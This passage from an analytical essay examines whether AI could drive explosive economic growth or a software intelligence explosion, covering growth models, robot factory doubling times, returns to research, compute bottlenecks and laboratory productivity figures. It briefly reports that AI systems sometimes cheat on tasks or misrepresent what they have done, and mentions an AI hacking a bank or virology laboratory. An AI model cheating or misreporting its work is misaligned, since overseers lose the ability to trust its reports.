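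Davidson reached a broadly similar view from the same theory. He gave a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive by 2100 and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow, which makes the overall chance more than 10%. An appendix gives his own figure as about 30%. The economists in the survey he cites were far more conservative. Every one of them thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by an average of less than 5% a year up to 2100, though the survey gave them no information about advanced AI.

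Erdil and Besiroglu's verdicts support the claim about size much more than the claim about suddenness. They judge whether an obstacle would prevent explosive growth, so an obstacle that only delayed it by 20 years would not count. Their case on regulation includes England's ban on exporting textile machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which lasted from the 1780s to the 1840s. The ban failed to stop smugglers from taking both abroad, but the technology still took decades to spread.

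Their reply on slow automation is similar. They think the gap between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation could be 30 to 40 years at most. If output rises ten-thousandfold over that period, growth averages 36% a year over 30 years and 26% over 40, and the second figure is below the threshold. They expect most of the growth to come near the end, when machines take over the last tasks limiting output, so growth would become explosive only after decades of slower growth.

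### Robots that build robot factories

The growth models mostly assume that an economy can have machine workers as soon as they are profitable. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group describes as a rough note, tries to estimate how long the physical building would take. It divides the process into three stages, which Forethought expects to begin after AI has sped up mental work, because physical tasks are harder to automate and building factories takes longer than copying software.

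In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches each job through cameras and microphones, gives advice in real time, and coordinates whole factories in the same way. Forethought multiplies three guesses to estimate a roughly tenfold gain in output. It guesses that bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones would double output, running every firm like the best firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. This would be a one-time increase, not a lasting rise in the growth rate, because people can only work so efficiently.

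The estimate seems high. It is based on the assumption that AI direction could close the gap between average and top firms everywhere, but some of that gap may come from better equipment or locations. The number of manual workers can double only if many people are willing to change jobs and there are tools for them to use.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and a network of factories can then make all the parts for more robots and factories. Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways.

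One way to estimate how fast factories could reproduce themselves is to compare the value they add each year with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, which doesn't change the ratio.) If the factories made only more factories, they would reproduce themselves in about two years. Forethought then argues that the gains from running around the clock would outweigh the costs it had left out, and that AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to a year or less.

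The other way is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three shifts at twice the normal pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But to double the number of robots in five months, builders would have to put up new factories in weeks instead of one or two years. Allowing for construction time raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management reduces it to about one year.

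The note's main text puts the first doubling at around a year, but the appendix that derives the figure concludes with "a few years". A one-year doubling time means growth of 100% a year and a three-year doubling time means 26%, so the difference determines whether even the robot stock would grow explosively. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled over six years, growing about 12% a year. Forethought also notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years, though each was a small part of an economy that supplied its inputs.

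The gap between this estimate and growth in the whole economy is bigger. A doubling time of two years assumes that the factories put everything they make into more factories, a savings rate of 100%. With a ratio of 0.48 ($2.6 trillion to $5.4 trillion), 25% savings and 5% depreciation, the capital-only model gives growth of 7% a year and a doubling time of about ten years. The robot industry could reinvest everything for a while because it starts small and investors can wait for their returns. Once it made up most of the economy, people would want to consume some of what it produced, and its growth would slow unless the machines had improved a great deal by then.

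Forethought expects robots to improve. In many industries, costs halve each time production doubles a certain number of times, about three for the US economy as a whole. Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things from the scale of atoms up. Forethought uses small organisms, which reproduce faster than large ones, to set a limit on how fast production could grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought concludes that physical production could eventually double in days or weeks. Flies and rats show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not that anyone could design a machine that does so and also builds other things people need, such as power stations. Forethought gives no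 engineering evidence that such a machine is close.

A separate calculation in the note reaches doubling times of a few hours, but it starts with the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots that exist today and assumes they multiply a billionfold. A growing economy also needs power stations, mines and roads, which already exist in huge numbers and so can double far fewer times. If the whole stock of equipment grew a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, and costs halved every three doublings, a doubling time of one year would fall to about five weeks.

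### Energy, land and the time it takes to build

Limits on land and energy would not stop explosive growth from starting. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the planet. Trammell and Korinek put present use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight at the surface. About 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, which leaves room for a 67-fold increase. If land and energy use grew in step with output at 30% a year, all the habitable land would be built up after 16 years, and energy use would have risen a thousandfold after 26. More efficient use would delay this, but the limits would still restrict how long the boom could last as well as how large it could get.

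Materials seem less likely to limit growth. Rare-earth metals, used in electronics and motors, occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so Trammell and Korinek expect that producers could always extract more with enough energy. They add that the share of income going to natural resources would be rising if resources were already holding growth back, but it isn't rising noticeably.

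This low share could mislead anyone forecasting a sudden boom, though. According to estimates Trammell and Korinek cite, firms find it hard to replace energy with other inputs in the short run but much easier over longer periods. An economy that doubles in one year, rather than 20, doesn't have time to redesign its machines around whatever is scarce. The price of energy or copper could then rise so steeply that spending on it takes up far more than 5% of income.

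Electricity for computers is an example. If the stock of AI chips kept doubling every ten months, there would be 64 times as many in five years. Unless chips became more efficient, they would need 64 times as much electricity, and supplying it would mostly require new power stations and transmission lines.

The time it takes to build machines can slow growth substantially. Suppose the capital-only economy would grow at 30% a year, ignoring depreciation, if new machines went into use at once. If they go into use a year after the economy pays for them, growth drops to 24%, because each year's new machines are paid for out of the previous year's smaller output. A three-year delay lowers growth to 18%. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years make only a minor difference in their own model, but the loss of 12 percentage points here is large. The loss is larger still in a faster-growing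 economy, where a three-year delay cuts growth from 100% a year to 38%.

Some of this delay is physical, and AI could shorten it with better planning and night shifts. Forethought says people have built very ambitious factories in under a year when they really tried. The rest of the delay comes from permits, court cases and local opposition. Residents can hold up a data centre or a power line for years because of its noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills, and a more intelligent developer wouldn't necessarily change their minds. Erdil and Besiroglu's discussion of regulation is mostly about laws on AI itself, but ordinary planning law might slow growth more, because it applies to every physical site.

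Builders also respond to opposition in one place by building elsewhere. Davidson argues that huge incentives would push governments to remove such obstacles, and that one country doing so would be enough. China's example supports him for growth of up to about 10% a year. At three times that rate, all the new mines, factories and power stations would have to fit within that one country or its willing trading partners.

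### The missing owner

None of these models assumes that a single owner or a single mind controls the machines. Hanson assumes competition throughout. In his model, investors move their money to wherever it earns more, and a machine worker earns what its work adds to output. This holds whether someone owns the machine or it is independent and repaying the cost of its own construction. The capital-only equation does not include ownership.

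Trammell and Korinek review some models in which rivalry between firms affects growth. In these models, an inventor earns a profit only until a competitor invents something better, so faster invention makes each new idea less profitable, and firms hold back on research. A single owner would have no competitors, but it would also have less reason to hurry.

Ownership could also affect the savings rate. With US manufacturing's output-capital ratio of 0.48, an economy that saves 25% of its output grows by 7% a year, while one that saves 80% grows by more than 33%. A single AI project with no shareholders to pay might well reinvest 80%, but so might a government that taxed heavily and built factories with the proceeds, or many competing investors who saw returns of 40% a year and put off spending them.

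## Whether AI can speed up its own improvement inside one laboratory

Factories and power stations take months or years to build, but a laboratory can use a better AI model in its research almost as soon as the model is ready. If each model helps to produce a better one, a single AI project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world without building anything. This is the modern version of Good's intelligence explosion, and it is probably the most likely way for one project to gain a sudden lead.

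Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software for this reason. The paper's 22 authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. Software here means the algorithms, data, code and working methods that go into AI, everything except the hardware. Better chips and higher revenue can also feed back into AI progress, but more slowly, because somebody has to make the chips. A software loop would be self-sustaining if progress kept speeding up without additional computers or human researchers.

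### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Let A be the efficiency of software. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, A doubles. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that the computing power needed to match a landmark image-recognition system from 2012 has fallen by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small changes.

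Charles Jones's version of Kremer's model describes how research produces such gains:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β).

R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β sets the strength of diminishing returns. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), so it gradually falls. Laboratories have kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more computers.

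Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so R = C·A and

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. In this model, machines could do all the research and still improve more and more slowly, whereas I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

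Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first takes 12 months.

| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years (41 months) |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 0 | the same | 10 years | no limit |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 20 years | no limit |

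Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With a difference of 0.5, the first doubling takes 12 months and all the others fit into the next 29 months. With a difference of 0.1, progress also accelerates, but so gradually that few people would call it sudden.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1, but the ratio doesn't determine how quickly it accelerates. With returns of 1.2, all the doublings take about 10 years if λ is 0.9 and β is 0.75, but about 29 years if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25.

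### A burst of progress from a loop that fades

In the table, AI researchers start out improving software no faster than today's human staff do, but they might start much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer would have enough computers to run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies employ now.

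Suppose research effort rises a thousandfold and λ is 0.5. Progress then becomes about 32 times as fast, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes less than 12 days instead of 12 months. Even if λ − β is −0.2, so that each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, efficiency would double 12 times in the first year. Software would then be about 4,000 times as efficient, and the next doubling would take about two months.

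So AI progress could be very sudden without any self-sustaining acceleration. But this calculation assumes that AI replaces all the human researchers at once and that research needs nothing except researchers. If AI took over the work gradually over five years, the speed-up would also be spread over those years. The result also depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.2, a thousand times as much research effort makes progress only four times as fast.

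### Why the time around the loop matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain speeds up research immediately. A real laboratory has to train a model, put it to work, find improvements and train the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it makes infinite growth much harder to reach.

Suppose each trip around the improvement loop takes three months and raises capability by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 by the end of the year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability never becomes infinite, because any period contains a finite number of trips and each adds a finite amount. The continuous equation with the same square gives hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite in a finite time. In continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential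 but always finite looks like a rare special case. Ord argues that it is the normal case once the model includes a generation time.

AI capability can become infinite in a finite time only if each round of improvement is enough shorter than the last for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time. A 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, works this way. Computers double in speed after two years, which makes the AI researchers running on them twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. These times add up to four years, when computer speed in the model becomes infinite.

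Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to get anywhere near zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but such changes soon stop producing improvements unless the model itself changes. Training a new model takes longer. Chan and colleagues note that the biggest training runs can take three months or more, although more efficient methods would shorten them and a laboratory can keep improving a model after its main training.

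Progress could be very fast even with a minimum generation time. If each loop improves AI by 30%, a six-month loop improves it 1.7-fold a year, and a two-week loop improves it more than 900-fold. Growth accelerates while the loop is getting shorter. Once the loop reaches its minimum length, growth is exponential at the new, much higher rate until AI approaches some limit on how good it can be.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit by comparing AI research to an epidemic. An epidemic's reproduction number is how many people each patient infects. Burtsev's equivalent is the research productivity gained from a small improvement in AI, divided by the productivity lost because further progress has become harder. If this number is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If it is 1.5, the gain can grow by at most 50%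 per cycle, however much research the laboratory does within each cycle.

His model also suggests that nobody would notice when a laboratory passed the threshold, because just above 1, gains grow so slowly that they look like ordinary progress. A laboratory below the threshold can also improve its AI very quickly by spending more on staff and computers, so fast progress isn't good evidence that AI is driving its own improvement.

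### What past research suggests about the returns

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the returns to research equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if both tripled every year, the returns would be 1. Researchers can therefore estimate the returns without measuring λ and β separately.

Two of the best-known estimates come from Forethought. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) puts the returns between 1 and 4. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates them at 1.2 from progress in computer vision, with a wide range on either side. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these estimates with Tadepalli's own and with work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho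 on chess programs and by Ho and Whitfill on language models and vision.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
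| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, and Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns alone would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else held it back and the returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI had taken over all the research.

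But four of the six ranges include values on both sides of 1, and a small error near 1 changes the answer from acceleration to slowdown. The figures also describe only past returns. Ord points out that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a blow-up, because the relationship between capability and progress could change later. Improvements may get harder to find once AI has made the easy ones.

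### The tasks left to people

The equation assumes that AI does all the research and that enough weak researchers can do the work of one brilliant one. Tadepalli thinks the second assumption is implausible because it implies that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model divides research into tasks, all of which a project has to do. AI can improve by becoming more efficient at the tasks it already does or by becoming capable of tasks that only people could do before. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough.

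Without new AI capabilities, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck, much as they would in the production of goods. On his main estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, free and unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise research output about sixfold at most. If AI could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. Without gains in efficiency, a laboratory with a fixed number of computers would have less AI labour for each task as it automated more of them.

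Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of that growth to better software. He calculates from the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still had to do.

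On these figures, new capabilities are arriving about three and a half times as fast as a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Efficiency gains are much closer to that threshold. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while the number of people in the laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives the returns of 1.07 in the table. When Tadepalli ran his model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, 49% of the runs led to an explosion. He cautions that this isn't a probability, since it depends on the input ranges he chose.

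The reassuring result for capability is less reliable than it seems. METR's 96 tasks have known human completion times, but most AI research doesn't divide neatly into tasks like these. A project may depend on judging which idea to pursue, which a test based on task length could easily miss. Ord adds that the time horizon could become infinite merely because an AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. Such an AI might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

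### How close present AI is to the threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the whole self-improvement loop as it works now, while people still do much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the research organisation Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

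The 15% comes from two other estimates. The first is that the returns to research are 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is that doubling the computing power used to train a model adds about 4.5 points to its score on the index. Doubling the software's efficiency is assumed to do the same. On these assumptions, 15% more research makes software 15% more efficient, which adds about one point to the score. If that point raises research productivity by 15% again, it is just enough to keep the loop going.

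Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point actually raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is roughly what 16 successive gains of 9% would produce. From the 9% estimate, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

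They call the fourfold figure "very likely to be an overestimate". Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Finally, the figure describes people's work, which is only one part of research, so the gain in total research productivity is probably smaller.

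The 9% may also understate the current gain per point, because it is an average over more than a year and recent points may have been worth more than earlier ones. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point has probably been rising.

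The threshold is just as uncertain. The threefold yearly improvement in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of the first and largest stage of training. Their paper also gives an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages combined. With research effort still tripling, that would raise the returns to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from their estimate of 9% per point to about 7%. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If this has made total research effort grow faster, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

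So the calibration can't show which side of the threshold the laboratories are on, but it does show what to measure. Most of the missing figures are in the companies' own records, including how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. The companies could also test how much a new model speeds up a research team.

### Whether experiments need more computers

AI systems that do research need computers both to run on and to test their ideas. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If a laboratory added a million AI researchers, they might spend most of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments.

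Suppose labour and the computing used for experiments each account for half of research effort, and that efficiency doubles if both double. If only the number of AI researchers doubles, efficiency rises by 41%. That supports only 41% more researchers in the next round, so the next gain is smaller and the feedback loop fades. The usual estimates of returns can fail to reflect this because, in the past, the number of experiments grew along with the number of researchers.

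How much this matters depends on whether better researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from the relative prices of researchers and computing, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues report that if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest a software explosion isn't possible. If small experiments can show what will work at full size, researchers can substitute for computing much more easily.

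Laboratories already use small experiments to predict how large models will perform, which favours the second possibility. However, predicting how an existing method will perform at a larger size is different from finding a new method that works only at that size.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found evidence of this second problem. In the main stage of training, software efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some apparent software progress therefore helps only if the laboratory also has bigger computers. If a laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power could expect only the 1.5-fold rate, the threshold in the Cunningham calibration would rise from 15% to more than 40% per point.

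Cunningham and colleagues take this finding seriously but suggest why it may exaggerate the problem. While computers kept growing, researchers had little reason to look for methods that worked best on small ones. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of machines would have strong reason to look for them, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

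Training data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. AI research is better placed than most fields to cope with this, because an AI can change a program, run it and learn from the result, whereas in biology it might have to wait weeks for the result of an experiment.

### What the laboratories report

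AI companies publish a growing number of figures on how much of their own research AI does, but outsiders can't check most of them. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also says that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in nearly all of this work.

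The share of work that AI does is a weak guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI took over tasks that used to fill 26% of staff time, and those tasks now took people no time, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. AI also helps with the remaining tasks, so the true gain could be larger. The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide, since writing code is only part of research. If writing code used to take 40% of researchers' time and AI now did 80% of that work, they could do about 1.5 times as much.

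Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the 26% also includes the tasks that limit the pace of research. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time spent on each and rated how far AI had automated them. It published the totals but not the list of tasks or their individual ratings.

Anthropic's productivity figures also vary. Lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, twice the gain its staff reported in the survey. People's impressions and line counts are both poor measures of research. Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, though those tools were much weaker than today's.

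Many people expect judgement to be the hardest part of research to automate. In April 2026, Anthropic compared the research decisions of Claude Mythos Preview with those of human researchers. The model's decisions were better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. The laboratories also report clear failures. GPT-6 can't solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days, and AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done.

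An experiment by METR, published in July 2026, suggests that adding more AI labour may bring little benefit once the easy improvements are gone. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which many human programmers had already competed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People could keep finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on a single task, so it is weak evidence about research in general, and a newer model might get further.

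In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave 8%. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI could build its successor but not much faster than people would.

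### A loop that runs through several laboratories

Laboratories learn from one another through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Burtsev shows that this exchange could make progress self-amplifying across the industry even if no laboratory could achieve this alone.

Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 0.7 of the original in the same laboratory and 0.4 in the other. Each laboratory alone falls short of the 1 needed for progress to accelerate, but the two together reach 1.1. If one stopped its ideas from leaking and learned nothing from its rival, its own progress would slow down.

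A single project could therefore accelerate alone only if its own reproduction number were above 1. The estimates of returns in the table do not show whether it would be, because they come from whole fields, where researchers could use one another's discoveries. If much of each company's past progress depended on ideas from elsewhere, the returns inside one closed laboratory would be lower than these estimates.

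## From better AI to more output: feedback loops and bottlenecks

If a laboratory's AI kept improving itself, its capabilities would grow explosively, but economic output also depends on everything the AI can't supply. For example, a construction firm with a free, faultless architect would still have to pour the concrete. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to disagreement about how much such bottlenecks limit growth.

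### Tasks that cannot replace one another

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between two inputs when their relative prices change. If σ is one half, a 10% fall in the relative price of one input raises the relative amount people buy by only about 5%. They therefore spend less on the cheaper input, and the inputs that are still expensive take up more of the budget.

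With σ at one half, output is a harmonic mean of the amounts of each task. For two equally important tasks done in amounts a and b, it is 2/(1/a + 1/b). If both amounts start at 1, output is 1. Raising a to 10 while b stays at 1 raises output to about 1.8, and making a infinite raises it to 2.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If machines can do some set of tasks without limit and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

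(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of the economy's spending that went to those tasks beforehand. When σ is one half, the exponent is 1. Making half of all tasks free, measured by what they cost, then only doubles output, and making 90% free raises it tenfold.

| Tasks that become free | Share of spending | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 2% | 1.01-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.06-fold |
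| All work a person could do at a computer | one-third | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Half of the economy | 50% | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| Nearly everything | 90% | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |

The gain depends heavily on σ. If σ is 1 or more, the gain is infinite, even for software alone, because people could use the free task in place of all the others.

Below that, each gain raises output once, and growth then slows unless machines take over more tasks. A tenfold rise in output would mean average growth of 26% a year if it took ten years, slightly below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, and 8% a year if it took 30.

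The formula holds the rest of the economy fixed, which is a strict assumption, because people who lost their jobs to machines would look for other work. Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold rise, which also left 10% of tasks to people, is ten times as large because all the workers move into the remaining tasks, giving each task ten times as many people. For computer work, with σ at 0.3, the gain rises from about 19% to about 48% if the displaced office workers can do the remaining human jobs as well as the people already in them. Few accountants could become electricians within a year, so 19% is probably closer for a sudden change and 48% for a slow one.

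### Steady growth when machines do almost everything

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, connect this arithmetic to Baumol's cost disease, a pattern the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Industries whose productivity rises quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving ones take up more of people's spending. In farming, the standard example, output per farmer has risen enormously, and partly for that reason food production is now a small part of rich economies.

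Automation therefore has two opposite effects on the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. The share rises as machines take over more tasks. But as machines multiply, their products get cheaper, and if σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on those products.

In one of the paper's examples, these effects balance. Machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and technology doesn't otherwise improve. If σ is one half and the fraction is 1%, growth settles at about 2% a year. After 230 years, people do only a tenth of all tasks, but growth is still about 2% and people still earn about two-thirds of all income.

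So machines could do almost everything in an economy that grew no faster than today's. Aghion and colleagues add that this holds only if automation is slow enough. Otherwise, the machines' share of income approaches 100% and the economy turns into the capital-only one described earlier. In their model, with savings of 20%, depreciation of 5% and σ at one half, the threshold is machines taking over 7.5% of the remaining tasks each year. Above it, growth settles at 15% a year. At 7.5% a year, machines would do 90% of tasks after about 30 years. The difference between 2% and 15% growth comes entirely from the pace of automation.

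### Growth paths with weak links

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the term "weak links" for tasks that every kind of production needs and that hold back total output when they lag. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI may well speed up growth, but that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on the essay, endorses the forecast in its title.

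Weak links could also make AI dangerous sooner. Damaging one link can break a whole chain, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could do great harm by hacking into a bank or a virology laboratory, long before it could make people much richer.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth in the United States. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation came from giving machines new tasks. If private businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth from then to 2023, even though machines would have kept getting better at their old tasks.

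These estimates rely on weak data about which tasks firms automated and when. No official record exists, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool estimate this, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as estimated, the lower limit on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulated the future with σ at 0.3. In the simulation, new ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more of the work of producing both goods and ideas.

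| | AI continues past trends | Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | grows 3.6 points a year | grows 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year in 2075 | above 6% a year by 2030 |
| Income per person around 2060 | 13% above its old trend | infinite |

Growth speeds up on both paths. The second path is hyperbolic, but it takes more than 30 years to reach infinity. It is also more a thought experiment than a forecast, since it starts from about twice the actual growth rate.

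On the slower path, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines will eventually be able to do every task, but it makes an enormous difference later. If they can, growth becomes hyperbolic. If people must always do 5% of the work, making the rest free raises output 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3, and growth then falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that people must always do include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

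Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, puts growth on the faster path at 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because automation would come earlier than in any scenario Jones and Tonetti consider. The objection is reasonable, because the computer industry's past record doesn't limit how fast AI could spread to new tasks. But accepting the 30% figure requires a reason to expect automation that fast.

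### When feedback overcomes diminishing returns

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network and reach a very different result. Better software speeds up research on chips, better chips speed up research on software, and higher output pays for more of both. They call growth "explosive" when it keeps accelerating, whatever its rate, so an economy growing at 3% a year could meet their condition. If the feedback strengths are constant, this growth is hyperbolic.

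The general test, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, measures how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input and combines these effects into one number. Growth accelerates if the number is above 1. A simplified version is

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_Y + 1.5 × f_A/β_A > 1.

Each f is the fraction of work that machines do in some part of the economy, and each β is the strength of diminishing returns in a field of research. Suppose the supply of machine labour rises by 1%. The terms give the further rise that eventually follows:

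- **Software, f_S/β_S.** Research effort on software rises by f_S per cent, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S per cent more efficient. The same computers then supply that much more machine labour.
- **Hardware, f_H/β_H.** Research on chips works in the same way, and better chips also supply more machine labour.
- **Production, f_Y.** Machines do a fraction f_Y of the work that people used to do in making goods and services. Output rises by f_Y per cent, and so does the money available for computers.
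- **General technology, 1.5 × f_A/β_A.** Research in the rest of the economy raises output, which also pays for computers. The factor of 1.5 is there because a richer economy builds more ordinary equipment too, assuming that such equipment earns one-third of income.

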